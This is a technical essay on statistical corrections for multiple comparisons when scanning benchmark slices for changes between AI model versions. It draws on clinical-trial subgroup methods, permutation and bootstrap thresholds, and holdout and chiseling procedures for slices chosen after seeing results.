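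Correcting a judge with old error rates can make a comparison less accurate. When Li used each agent's error rates to correct its successor's scores, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction needs labels for the outputs under test. In prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, people grade a random sample of those outputs. The simplest form averages the human grade minus the judge grade over the sample, adds the result to the judge's overall average, and accounts for the uncertainty in that adjustment. With 30 human-graded essays per topic, the p-value in the essay example rose to 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to grade by hand, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

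Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, so a scan of 100 non-overlapping slices would need 3,000 labels for each model. An evaluator with a smaller budget can run the scan on the judge's grades and then have people regrade every item in the flagged slices. This catches false alarms caused by generous grading, but it misses signals hidden by harsh grading.

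## What the guarantee covers when slices overlap

Strictly, an alarm from a permutation test supports only the claim that something in the slice changed. Most people will read it as evidence that the model improved on the slice on average, but when some items improve and others get worse, the slice can change without its average improving.

### A slice that gains and loses

Suppose a slice has 40 items. The old model always solves only items 1 to 20, and the new model always solves only items 11 to 30. The new model has gained ten items and lost ten, so both models solve half the items. The mean difference over the slice is zero, which makes the average null true, but the no-change null is false because 20 items have different results.

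Further training often produces such mixtures. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks and counted the gained and lost answers separately. After training to follow instructions, models lost some correct answers about culture and general knowledge and gained many in mathematics. The usual score reports only the net change, 100(G − L)/N for G gains and L losses among N items (*Self-Preservation in Language Models*, 2026), so ten gains and ten losses give zero, the same as no change.

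However, wins and losses in a single run don't disprove the no-change null. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models guess at random on questions with two options, the first will be right and the second wrong on 25% of them. On 40 such questions, the expected result is ten wins and ten losses, as in the slice above. Only repeated runs can distinguish guessing from real change, because the guessers' wins fall on different items each time. The difference matters for safety because a scan based on net wins will not detect a model that has learned ten new exploits and forgotten ten old ones, though such a model may give an attacker something new.

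Evaluations can fail to separate the two hypotheses. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* states its hypothesis about the mean difference over a population of tasks, but calculates the p-value by assuming that the differences are symmetric around zero. It repeats each test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as a check under different assumptions, but that test also assumes symmetry, so it can't reveal whether that assumption fails.

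### How overlap lowers the threshold

Wang works out the consequences for clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients to a treatment or a control group (the trial's two arms) and ask which of many overlapping subgroups benefit. If the treatment has no effect and outcomes vary equally in all subgroups, the correlation between the statistics of subgroups A and B is approximately

shared members / √(members of A × members of B).

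The denominator is the geometric mean of the two sizes. In the earlier eight-question example, slices A and B had six questions each and shared four, so the formula gives 4/6, or 0.67. For a subgroup of 100 patients inside one of 400, it gives 100/200, or 0.5. Subgroups that share no members have a correlation of zero.

The HIV trial that Wang reanalyzed, ACTG 175, shows how much this helps. The family consisted of all participants, the two levels of each of eleven baseline variables (such as age under 40 and age 40 or over), and every combination of two levels from different variables. After Wang removed small subgroups and duplicates, 221 remained, and their test statistics had an average correlation of 0.27. At Wang's one-sided level of 2.5%, the critical value for the largest of 221 normal statistics with these correlations is 3.48. Holm's procedure ignores the overlap and starts at 3.69.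 For the same effect, a subgroup needs about 12% more patients to pass Holm's first threshold than to pass 3.48. About 100 independent tests would have the same 3.48 threshold as these 221 overlapping ones.

In the main comparison, Wang's procedure confirmed 188 of the 221 subgroups and Holm's confirmed 179. The gain was modest because the treatment worked so well that 162 subgroups had statistics above 3.69 and would have passed under either procedure. For the weaker drug combination, Wang's procedure confirmed 73 subgroups and Holm's confirmed 62.

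An analyst can calculate the effective number of tests before seeing any outcomes, because the formula uses only subgroup membership. Wang recommends doing this to judge whether a family is worth testing. If a treatment works equally well for everyone, a subgroup with a fraction q of the patients has a statistic of about √q times the overall one. A trial of a workshop for job seekers had an overall statistic of 2.1 for depressive symptoms, so with a critical value near 3.5 there was little hope of confirming an effect in any of its 129 subgroups. No procedure that controlled the FWER confirmed one.

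### Why shuffling is exact for one null and not the other

Wang sets the threshold by re-randomization, which shuffles patients between the arms using the trial's original assignment procedure and keeps every outcome fixed. If the treatment changed nobody's outcome in a subgroup, that subgroup's shuffled statistics are exactly those that other assignments would have produced. The FWER guarantee therefore holds for any number of patients, even if the treatment has large effects in other subgroups.

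This reasoning fails if only the average effect is zero, because moving a patient to the other arm gives that arm an outcome the patient might not have had there. Studentizing the statistic solves the problem for a single subgroup in large samples. But a scan also requires the correlations between subgroups to match, and studentizing doesn't ensure this.

Wang demonstrates the failure with ten subgroups. Half of each subgroup's patients form a core shared by all ten, and the other half belong to that subgroup alone. Twice as many patients receive the treatment as the control. Outcomes have a mean of zero in both arms, so no subgroup benefits on average and every alarm is false. But the treatment changes how much outcomes vary. In the core, their standard deviation is 2 (variance 4) with the treatment and 0.5 (variance 0.25) with the control. Among the patients who belong to only one subgroup,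 these values are swapped.

Two subgroups have only the core in common, so the correlation between their statistics is the core's share of the total variance. The real trial and the shuffled data give different shares:

| | Variance from the core | Variance from the private part | Core's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trial | 4/2 + 0.25/1 = 2.25 | 0.25/2 + 4/1 = 4.125 | 0.35 |
| Shuffled data | (2 × 4 + 0.25)/3 = 2.75 | (2 × 0.25 + 4)/3 = 1.5 | 0.65 |

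In the real trial, the control arm is half the size of the treated arm, so its variance counts twice as much. Most of that variance lies in the private parts of the slices, which keeps the correlation low. Shuffling fills both arms from one pool in which two thirds of the outcomes come from treated patients, so the treated patients' variance counts twice as much as the controls'. Most of the treated patients' variance lies in the core.

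The shuffled data therefore make the ten subgroups look more alike than they are. The threshold is 2.64 when it should be 2.76, and the FWER approaches 3.5% instead of 2.5% as the trial grows. With 50 subgroups and three treated patients for every control, the FWER approaches 6.4%. If the control arm is larger, the threshold is too high and the scan is too cautious.

With arms of equal size, the two correlations in this example are both 0.5 and the error rate is correct. Wang proves that re-randomization controls the error rate for average effects in large samples if the arms are equal, or if the treatment leaves the pattern of variation unchanged except for its overall scale. A treatment that raises every outcome by the same amount meets the second condition. The failure requires both unequal arms and effects that vary between patients.

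### A second threshold from the multiplier bootstrap

The multiplier bootstrap sets a threshold for average effects without moving anyone between arms:

1. For each patient in a subgroup, calculate how far the outcome is from the average of the patient's own arm in that subgroup.
2. Draw one random number per patient from a standard normal distribution, and multiply the patient's deviations by it in every subgroup that contains the patient.
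3. Combine the results into a simulated difference between the arms for each subgroup, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the upper 2.5% point of the recorded maxima as the threshold.

The bootstrap keeps patients in their own arms, so each arm's variability keeps its proper weight. It reproduces the overlap by giving each patient the same random number in every subgroup. In the ten-subgroup example, it recovers the correct correlation of 0.35 in large samples.

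The bootstrap can fail badly in small subgroups. Wang simulated trials of a useless treatment with 200 patients, 1,497 subgroups and twice as many treated patients as controls. The bootstrap produced at least one false claim in 40% of these trials. Some subgroups had as few as five patients in an arm. In groups that small, as in very small slices, the estimated standard error can be much too small by chance, and the bootstrap's normal draws don't reproduce this. Even Holm's procedure produced false claims in 12% of the trials when it used t-tests, which are also unreliable in such small groups.

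Wang's procedure, ATHOS, runs a step-down scan with each method and confirms a subgroup only if both reject its null hypothesis. A false claim then requires both scans to make an error, so ATHOS keeps both guarantees, which are exact for the no-change null and approximate, in large samples, for the average null. ATHOS made false claims in 2.6% of trials in the setting where the bootstrap failed 40% of the time, and in 2.3% of all 42,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect.

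The approximate guarantee does not always hold. In a version of the ten-subgroup example with yes-or-no outcomes and about 23 control patients per subgroup, ATHOS had an FWER of 4.1%. Both of its thresholds were too low, so requiring subgroups to pass both could not help. In ACTG 175, where the arms were about equal, re-randomization alone confirmed the same 188 subgroups as ATHOS, and the bootstrap alone confirmed seven more.

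### Power, and the cost of splitting the data

Requiring both methods to agree can only reduce power, but the loss is small. In simulations with equal arms, ATHOS found a real subgroup almost exactly as often as re-randomization alone. The bootstrap alone had up to six percentage points more power in trials of up to 1,000 patients, but its false-alarm rate was often too high in those trials.

The comparison with other methods shows when overlap is worth exploiting. Wang's sample-splitting design picks the three most promising subgroups in one half of the patients and tests only those, with Holm's procedure, in the other half. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which each method confirmed the one subgroup that really benefited:

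| Simulated family | ATHOS | Holm, t-tests | Holm, exact tests | Split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,537 subgroups, real one has 20% of 2,000 patients | 86 | 84 | 81 | 45 |
| 321 subgroups, real one has 6% of 2,000 patients | 65 | 53 | 44 | 34 |
| 50 subgroups, little overlap | 36 | 35 | 30 | 19 |
| 50 subgroups, heavy overlap | 50 | 33 | 27 | 7 |

When the 50 subgroups overlap little, they are equivalent to 46 independent tests, and ATHOS has almost the same power as Holm's procedure with t-tests. When they overlap heavily, they are equivalent to 12 independent tests, and ATHOS has 50% more power than Holm's procedure.

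Splitting the sample loses much more power than any of these corrections, because the real subgroup has to rank near the top in one half of the data and then pass a test in the other. In the first row, testing ten subgroups in the second half instead of three raised the power to 55%, but testing 25 gave no further gain. Splitting does worse when subgroups overlap heavily, presumably because the real subgroup's neighbors look almost as good and take its place among the three chosen for testing. Splitting does let researchers use the first half's outcomes to choose what to test, whereas ATHOS requires them to fix the family of subgroups without looking at treatment effects.

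### Effects that cancel

Averaging over strata with different effects can cause false alarms even when the arms are equal on average. In *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations*, Luschei and Brannath (2026) consider three strata that make up one sixth, one sixth and two thirds of the patients, with treatment effects of 0, +4 and −1 respectively. A trial tests two overlapping groups, one with all three strata and one with only the second and third. The benefits and harms cancel exactly in both groups, so the null hypothesis of zero average effect is true for each.

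The standard method takes the number of patients from each stratum as given and calculates the threshold from the remaining noise. Suppose 500 patients come from the second and third strata, where the treatment effects are 4 and −1. The expected number from the second is 100, but a trial could easily enroll 110. The average effect among the 500 patients would then be (110 × 4 − 390 × 1)/500 = 0.1. With the noise level that Luschei and Brannath assume, that is 2.2 standard errors, enough to raise a false alarm on its own. They found an FWER of 18% to 19% at a nominal 2.5%. Going from 250 to 1,000 patients didn't help, because the chance variation in the mix of patients shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

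In a wider set of simulations with strongly opposed effects, the average FWER was 31%. A bootstrap that also redraws the number of patients in each stratum reduced it to 3.4% with 500 patients and 2.8% with 1,000. The largest remaining errors came from trials in which a stratum made up less than 1% of the population.

Luschei and Brannath note that the standard tests remain valid for the stronger hypothesis that no stratum benefits. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one stratum benefits, not which one. They also point out that the problem occurs with a single population, so it doesn't come from the correction for multiple tests.

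### What carries over to benchmark items

These results concern patients, and applying them to benchmark items is an inference from the tests' similar structure. The closest match is a comparison between a new model and a reference model in which the evaluator swaps the two models' results within each item.

This swap avoids the problem of unequal arms because every item contributes one difference between the models, and swapping only changes its sign. Suppose the items are a random sample and the average null is true in both of two slices. Then, in large samples, the slices' shuffled net wins have the right variances and correlation, even if gains and losses cancel. To estimate that correlation with Wang's formula, the evaluator should count disagreements instead of items, because items with equal results contribute nothing.

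Two mathematical results support this. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) shows that for a single hypothesis, flipping signs gives the right error rate in large samples even when the contributions are very skewed. For many hypotheses at once, *Confidence regions for a mean from sign-flipped residuals* (Zinovev, 2026) proves that the step-down maximum controls the FWER for one-sided hypotheses about means at any sample size if the observations are symmetric around their means. Here, an observation is the set of one item's contributions to all the slices. If two slices gain on the items they share and lose on the others, the contributions aren't symmetric and only the large-sample argument applies. Zinovev also shows why the evaluator should flip the differences themselves, not their deviations from the average. With ten normally distributed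 observations, flipping the deviations rejected a true hypothesis 10.4% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

The evaluator also has to decide what the average is over. If the claim is only about the items in the benchmark, the swap wrongly treats gains and losses that recur in every run as noise. In the slice of 40 items, the real net wins are always zero, but the shuffled ones have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so the threshold is stricter than necessary.

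If the claim is about a subject such as virology, the items are a sample of possible questions, and a benchmark may include too many of the kind the new model improved on. Luschei and Brannath describe this problem. Rerunning the same items more often doesn't solve it. Repeated runs of an item form a cluster, so the evaluator should swap them all together. If the new model solves an item in all of five runs and the old model in none, swapping whole sets of runs gives a difference of +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling the ten runs individually gives a standard deviation of only a third, which leaves out most of the variation between items and sets the threshold too low for a claim about the subject.

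The arms become unequal again when an evaluator runs one model more often than the other. For example, running the new model three times per item and the reference once, then shuffling the individual runs, produces the three-to-one design in which Wang found the largest errors. Running both models equally often avoids this.

### Why a slice should use only its own items

Wang's exact guarantee for the no-change null depends on locality, meaning that a subgroup's statistic uses only the outcomes of its own members. Net wins on a slice are also local, so a real gain elsewhere leaves the test of an unchanged slice valid, as in the earlier example of two overlapping slices. A comparison with a reference model therefore supports strong control of the FWER.

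The evaluator can lose locality by accident. Net wins divided by the square root of the slice's own number of disagreements is a local statistic, but a statistic is not local if it uses a standard error estimated from the whole benchmark's results or a difficulty adjustment fitted to all the results under test. Wang notes that fitting the adjustment separately within each subgroup, without using the treatment labels, preserves locality. For a slice, this means fitting it only to the slice's own items and ignoring which model produced each result.

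When a slice is compared with the rest of the benchmark, a change anywhere else changes the comparison group. Suppose a benchmark has four topics of 100 items each. The model passes 60% of the items in three topics and refuses every item in the fourth, which counts as failing. For each of the first three topics, the pass rate outside the topic is the average of 60%, 60% and 0%, or 40%. Each therefore has a lift of 20 percentage points, about 3.5 standard errors, and the scan will probably flag all three. These alarms would come from the refusals rather than from any special strength in the three topics, though one could say that the three null hypotheses are false, since belonging to one of these topics now predicts success.

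A real signal in one slice can also hide a real signal in another. Suppose the model passes every item on exploits, 55% on virology and 40% on each of the other two topics. Virology is above the two ordinary topics, but the pass rate outside it is 60%, so its lift is −5 points. A scan for high lifts would report exploits and miss virology. Step-down maxT doesn't fix this, because removing the exploits slice from the table lowers the threshold but leaves the exploit items in virology's comparison group.

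Even though the guarantee is local, alarms on overlapping slices can all come from the same change. If the new model improved only on firmware written in Rust, the no-change null is false for firmware, for Rust and for every other slice that contains some of those items. In Wang's simulations with one real subgroup among 1,537, ATHOS correctly confirmed an average of 15.3 subgroups per trial because so many others overlapped the real one. Geneticists face the same problem with combinations of variants. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* explains that ordinary shuffling simulates data in which no variant has any effect, so a combination that contains one strong variant looks extreme even if the other variants add nothing. The paper uses a conditional permutation instead.

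A simpler check for a benchmark is to remove the items a slice shares with a stronger slice and test the rest. If the firmware slice shows no gain without its Rust programs, this suggests that its gain came from the shared items, although there may be too few remaining items to detect a gain. The correction covers this test only if the family of tested slices included the reduced slice from the start.

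## Slices drawn after the results were seen

The max-statistic correction can cover slices that an evaluator drew after seeing the results, but only if the evaluator can determine where the boundaries would fall in shuffled data. Boundaries that depend only on the items stay the same in every shuffle, so the correction works as usual. If an algorithm drew the boundaries from the results, the evaluator can rerun it on every shuffle. But if a person or a language model drew them after reading transcripts (records of what the tested model wrote and did), nobody knows which other slices they might have drawn, and the correction is not enough by itself.

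### Boundaries that depend only on the items

An evaluator who already knows the results can still split a benchmark at the median question length. The median depends only on the questions, so shuffling the results doesn't change it. Shuffling also doesn't change a question's topic, format or source. Slices based on these properties are therefore the same in every column of the max-statistic table, as the proof of the guarantee requires.

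The reason for choosing a property to slice by matters, regardless of when the evaluator chose it. If an evaluator tries length, topic and format, then reports only length because it gave the most striking slice, the choice depended on the results. The family must then include the slices from all three properties.

More generally, a boundary can depend on anything that the shuffle leaves unchanged. When the shuffle swaps two models' results within each item, the items on which the models disagree stay the same, so "items that exactly one model solved" is a valid slice. "Items that the old model failed" is not valid, because the swaps can change which items those are. In the earlier example, where two models guess on 40 two-option questions, the old model fails about 20, and the new model gets about ten of those right by luck. The old model can't win any question in this slice, so the new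 model has ten wins and no losses, which gives a p-value of 1/1,024 even though both models are guessing. The evaluator can avoid this by defining the slice by the old model's failures in a separate run.

Answer length and the number of tools a model used are also results, even though they are not grades, so a slice of "items with long answers" changes when the evaluator swaps the answers.

A language model can draw boundaries from the items alone. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, present a method that sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of capabilities:

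1. A language model describes the capability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups and keeps dividing each group until every item stands alone.
4. A language model summarizes the capability that each group has in common, working from the smallest groups upward.

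The program adds the tested model's results only after these four steps, so the tree would be the same in every shuffle. The tree for a competition mathematics benchmark showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those applying trigonometry to geometry.

Every group with at least two items is a slice. Each division creates at least two branches, so a benchmark of 1,000 items has at most 999 slices, many of them nested. EvalTree works down the tree and uses a binomial test to compare each group's accuracy with a user-set threshold. It reports a group as a weakness if the group and all its sufficiently large subgroups are significantly below the threshold. It can look for strengths in the same way, which would suit a scan for dangerous capabilities.

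Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of these tests. They leave users to adjust for it by choosing a threshold, but nobody knows how much a stricter threshold reduces the error rate. An evaluator could instead apply minP to all the groups in the tree, because the tree doesn't depend on the results, and simulate results as for any fixed threshold. The extra condition on subgroups can only remove alarms, so it doesn't increase the false alarm rate.

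The evaluator has to save the tree before looking at the results, because the descriptions and the clustering can differ from run to run. Someone who rebuilds the tree until an interesting group appears is using the results to choose the groups.

### Boundaries that an algorithm found in the results

Now suppose a program chooses the length cut-off that makes the result look best. In the earlier example of eight questions on which two models disagree, the new model won the six shortest questions and lost the two longest. The program tries every cut-off, finds that the six shortest questions have the most net wins, and reports them as a slice.

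If the evaluator had chosen this slice in advance, its p-value would be 4/256, or 1.6%. But with different results, the program would have chosen a different cut-off. The evaluator therefore runs the program on all 256 arrangements of wins and losses, and records the net wins at the cut-off it chooses each time. The chosen cut-off gives six or more net wins in 10 of the 256 arrangements, so the corrected p-value is 10/256, or 3.9%. Geneticists do the same when they use the data to choose a window of rare variants.

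This also works when there are too many possible slices to list. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) search for groups of people whom a classifier treats unfairly. A group can combine any values of any attributes. In SRE-Bench, which has four programming languages and four kinds of software, the same rule would allow 15 sets of languages and 15 sets of kinds, which makes 225 slices. Each new attribute multiplies the number. Their program therefore starts from a random group, changes one attribute at a time to raise the score until it stops rising, and repeats this from other starting points. They then test the highest-scoring group by comparing its score with the distribution of the highest scores under the null hypothesis.

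*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) describes a similar search that uses simulated data instead of shuffles. The simulation assumes that the classifier's predicted probabilities are correct. An evaluator who has a predicted pass rate for every item could simulate results in the same way.

The search must treat the real and shuffled data alike, but it doesn't have to find the true best slice. If a program uses 100 random starts on the real data and only one on each shuffle, it has more chances to find a high score in the real data, which causes false alarms. The rerun on each shuffle must also repeat every other step that used the results, such as fitting a difficulty adjustment or choosing a minimum slice size.

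By itself, this comparison gives only weak control of the FWER, so the evaluator can trust that something has changed but not that any particular topic has. Suppose a program first tests the new model's overall gain at the 5% level and examines individual topics only if that gain is significant. In at least 95% of shuffles, it stops at the first step and returns a score of zero, so the threshold for the best score is zero. If the new model has become much better at writing exploits, the program passes the first step, and every topic with more wins than losses then exceeds the threshold. That could include nearly half of the topics in which nothing changed.

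To claim an effect in a specific slice, the evaluator must list every slice the search could have returned and score all of them in every shuffle, including those the search would have skipped. This is ordinary maxT, which has strong control if the shuffle is valid and each statistic uses only its own slice's items. A search that always checks every candidate, like the one for the best length cut-off, already meets the requirement to list and score every slice.

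Even then, the alarm doesn't confirm the slice's exact boundary. If the new model had really improved only on questions 1 and 2 and won the next four by luck, the program would still have reported all six. The alarm would be correct, because the model did improve on part of the slice, but the other four questions would be there by chance.

Neuroscientists often make this mistake with recordings of brain activity. A common permutation test groups neighboring time points and sensors into clusters and compares the largest cluster with the largest in shuffled data. Sassenhagen and Draschkow warn in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* that researchers use this test to say when an effect began or ended, which the test cannot establish.

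*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a program that looks for slices where a model makes unusually large errors. It corrects its search without rerunning it, by testing the slices in sequence with a method called alpha-investing. The method starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each rejection, so the user doesn't have to know the number of tests in advance. It limits the ratio of expected false rejections to expected total rejections, a weaker guarantee than control of the FWER.

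Slice Finder also filters slices before testing them, keeping only those whose effect exceeds a minimum size in the same data. Chung and colleagues set this minimum to 0.4 in several experiments, an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If a slice of 50 items from a large dataset passes this filter, its p-value is about 0.2% or less, so almost every slice that passes the filter by chance will also pass the test.

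### Boundaries that a reader found in the transcripts

A person who reads the transcripts and then names a slice has also searched the results. But nobody can repeat that search, because the person remembers the real results.

Correcting only for the slices that the reader reports is invalid. If the reader always reports the most striking slice, correcting for one slice is no correction. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senn and Harrell, who liken the practice to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of naming a horse.

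The eight questions show how large the error can be. Suppose the reader could have found a common theme in any six of them. The family then has 28 slices, one for each way to choose six questions from eight. At least one slice has six net wins whenever the new model wins at least six questions. This happens in 28 + 8 + 1 = 37 of the 256 arrangements, so the correct p-value is 14.5%. Testing the chosen slice alone gives 1.6%, and Bonferroni's correction for 28 slices gives 44%.

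The p-value depends on which slices the evaluator could have reported:

| Slices that could have been reported | Number of slices | Arrangements with six or more net wins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 to 6 only | 1 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The shortest questions, with any cut-off | 8 | 10 | 3.9% |
| Any unbroken run of questions | 36 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Any six questions | 28 | 37 | 14.5% |
| Any set of questions | 255 | 37 | 14.5% |

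The p-value depends less on the number of possible slices than on how freely a slice can include wins and leave out losses. There are more unbroken runs than sets of six, but the runs have a much lower p-value because a run must include any losses that fall between its wins.

In the last two rows, only the total number of wins matters, and the p-value is the same as for a test of all eight questions. A slice therefore gives no evidence beyond the overall result if the reader can group the questions in any way. Real readers have less freedom, because the questions in a slice must have something in common. For six-question slices, the correct p-value is between 1.6% and 14.5%, but its exact value is unknown.

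Comparing a slice with the rest of the benchmark provides no evidence if the slice could be any set of targets chosen after seeing the results. For example, Astra solved ten of the 22 targets on Sandbox Bench. If a reader could choose any five targets as a slice, every shuffle would also contain five successes to choose, so the p-value would be 100%.

Unlike a person who has seen the real results, a new copy of a language model has no memory of them. TextDiff, which Zeng and colleagues use as a baseline, gives a language model samples of items that the tested model failed and passed, and prompts it to propose weaknesses that might explain the difference. TextDiff then selects the proposed weaknesses with the lowest scores. An evaluator could rerun this whole procedure on shuffled grades, with a new copy of the language model each time.

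Rerunning the search on shuffled data is much harder when the reader can see transcripts. If the evaluator shuffles passes and fails among items, a transcript of a successful attack may carry the grade "fail", and the reader can see the contradiction. Swapping two models' transcripts together with their grades avoids this, but the test is then valid only if the transcripts are interchangeable too. Even if the new model differs only in writing style, the reader may search the real and shuffled data differently, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

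### Correcting for every slice that the reader could name

One remedy is to define a family of slices wide enough to include any that the reader might name. A language model can help by listing several hundred plausible slices from the items alone, before anyone shows it the results. The reader may then study the transcripts freely but can report only slices on the list. The wider family raises the threshold, and a real pattern missing from the list goes unreported.

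*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows that the family of groups can even be infinite. The method resamples the data with replacement many times. In each resample, it finds the group whose result rises furthest above its value in the original data, after an adjustment for group size. The distribution of these largest increases gives a margin for every group at once. Subtracting the margin from a group's result gives a lower bound. In large samples, all the bounds hold together with a probability of, say, 95%, so someone can pick a group because of its result and still trust its bound.

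One example tested prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The test covered 1,275 intervals of an input variable that ran from 0 to 5. Based on 4,000 data points, it showed with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1.

The family of groups must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For intervals this number is two, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. A reader who can group the items in any way has no such limit, so this method gives that reader no guarantee.

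Small slices have the widest margins. In the basic version, the margin is inversely proportional to the square of the group's share of the data, so a slice with a tenth of the items has a margin 100 times as wide as the whole benchmark's. Cherian and Candès rescale the errors to make the bounds usable for smaller groups, but the guarantee is still only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the rescaled bounds held simultaneously in 84% of trials with 100 data points, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so an evaluator should expect more errors than the stated level implies.

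Vesely and Finos (2021), in *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests*, allow any subset but make a weaker claim about it. They use closed testing to calculate a lower bound on the proportion of real effects in all subsets of hypotheses simultaneously. If each benchmark item is a hypothesis, the reader can choose any slice after seeing the results and get a lower bound on how many of its items changed.

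With six wins and two losses on the eight questions, this bound is zero for every slice because the total is not significant. If the new model had won all eight, any set of five or more questions would be significant, with a p-value of at most 1/32. The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that at most four of the eight questions were unchanged, and so that at least two of any six had changed.

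### Testing the slice on new data

Another remedy is a holdout, a set of items whose results nobody looks at during the search. Those results can't influence how the reader draws the slices, so the ordinary tests are valid again on the holdout. If the reader considers many slices but tests only three on the holdout, they need to correct for only three tests.

*SubROC* (2025) splits the data in an automated search for groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly. It searches for groups in one part and tests them on the other. For each group, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the second part with the same size and balance of outcomes, and checks how often they score as extremely as the group. It then corrects for the number of groups with a method that controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported groups that are false alarms, under any dependence between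 tests. Cherian and Candès also recommend splitting the data to flag groups from an infinite family with FDR control.

It must be possible to apply a slice's definition to new items without seeing their results. "Tasks that need a network connection" meets this requirement, but "tasks on which the model recovered from an early mistake" does not, because it describes what happened in the transcript. Zeng and colleagues have a language model decide whether a test item belongs to a described capability, which keeps the decision separate from the result.

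Related items also have to stay on the same side of the split. If some compiled forms of an SRE-Bench program were in the search half and others in the holdout, a lucky run on that program could help create a slice and then appear to confirm it. An evaluator who adjusts the slice boundary after seeing the holdout results needs a fresh holdout.

The main drawback is lower power. Suppose a slice contains 20 questions on which two models disagree, and the new model has an 80% chance of winning each one. A test of all 20 at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If half the questions go to the search, a test of the other ten has only a 38% chance. The search half also has to reveal the slice, and Wang's simulated trials showed how often it fails to do so. Müller and colleagues point out that if the second stage doesn't confirm a candidate, the researcher has nothing to report.

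Writing new items for the chosen slice avoids this loss, but good items in virology or cybersecurity take experts a long time to write. Running both models again on the same items is faster. If the slice's no-change null is true, choosing the slice for its first results doesn't make the new results more likely to favor either model. A test that uses only the new results is therefore valid, and the evaluator can use every item in the slice.

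Rerunning helps only if the models sample their answers at random, because a deterministic model would repeat its first answers. Even then, a claim about a whole subject needs new items, since the reader may have chosen the old ones because they suit the new model.

### Revealing the results step by step

A holdout divides the data once, before anyone knows where the interesting slice is. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) wastes less data by revealing results gradually. Its procedure starts with the whole population as the candidate group and shrinks it step by step. The analyst sees only the data outside the current group and uses them to decide what to remove next. The data inside the group play no part in choosing its boundary, so the analyst can test the group on them as if they were new.

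The procedure suits someone who wants to read transcripts. Suppose an evaluator wants to find a kind of hacking task that a model solves more than half the time, and the results of all 120 tasks are hidden.

1. The evaluator reveals the 30 tasks that look least promising from their descriptions, and reads the transcripts.
2. The model usually failed when a task needed a network connection. The evaluator excludes the 40 other tasks that need one, and can now read those transcripts as well.
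3. The evaluator tests the remaining 50 tasks at a level of 2%. At a true success rate of 50%, the chance of 33 or more successes is 1.6%, so 33 successes are enough to report the slice.
4. If the test fails, the evaluator can exclude more tasks, read their transcripts and test again.

The evaluator can use any reasoning or software to choose what to exclude. Several tests share the error budget. The levels must satisfy

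(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … ≥ 1 − α,

so after a first test at 2%, a second test can use 3.06% and keep the total at 5%. The second test also gets some help from the first one's failure. The evaluator knows that the 50 tasks had at most 32 successes, and after reading the newly excluded transcripts, can calculate the largest number that the remaining tasks could contain. Cheng and colleagues take this limit into account when they set the next threshold, which is never higher than it would otherwise be and can be much lower.

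For pass/fail results, the chance of reporting a slice whose success rate is at or below the cut-off is at most α, even in small samples. To compare two models, an evaluator can count one model's wins among their disagreements as successes and set the cut-off at half. In every simulation that compared chiseling with ordinary data splitting using the same initial split, chiseling found better groups, as judged by a measure that combines a group's size with how far its average exceeds the cut-off. In one setting with 1,500 people, its best result was 38% higher.

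Chiseling has its own limitations. The evaluator can't put a task back after seeing its result, so an early mistake may remove part of the real slice. The search needs a starting point, which may come from earlier knowledge or from a small initial sample of results. The basic version reports only one slice. The exact guarantee assumes that the items are independent, so it doesn't hold if many are versions of the same program. Someone also has to keep the remaining results hidden, which is impossible if the evaluator has already read them all.

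Another approach hides only part of each result. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (Gui, Small and Ren, 2026) compares pairs of similar people in which one person received a treatment. At first, the analyst sees the size of the difference within each pair but not its direction. The procedure reveals more as decisions are made, while still controlling the FDR. In an evaluation, the reader could see which items the two models disagreed on but not which model won on each item.

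Gui and colleagues note that procedures of this kind can have almost no power when there are only a few subgroups to find, and they add a calibration step to reduce the problem. Low power would matter in a slice scan, where an evaluator may expect only one or two real signals.

### Limiting how often a search reports anything

An evaluator can also control how often the search as a whole raises an alarm. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (León and Anderson, 2026) does this for clinical trials in which researchers look for patients whom a generally useful treatment doesn't help. One of its methods, forest search, lists every sufficiently large subgroup defined by one or two cut-offs, such as older patients with a low hormone receptor level.

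Forest search checks a subgroup by splitting its patients in half at random many times, and keeps the subgroup only if both halves show the effect in at least 90% of the splits. These halves are not a true holdout, because they come from the same data that suggested the subgroup. León and Anderson show that the check is approximately the same as one ordinary test at the 5% level. Repeatedly splitting the same benchmark results to validate a slice therefore does not correct for having searched many slices.

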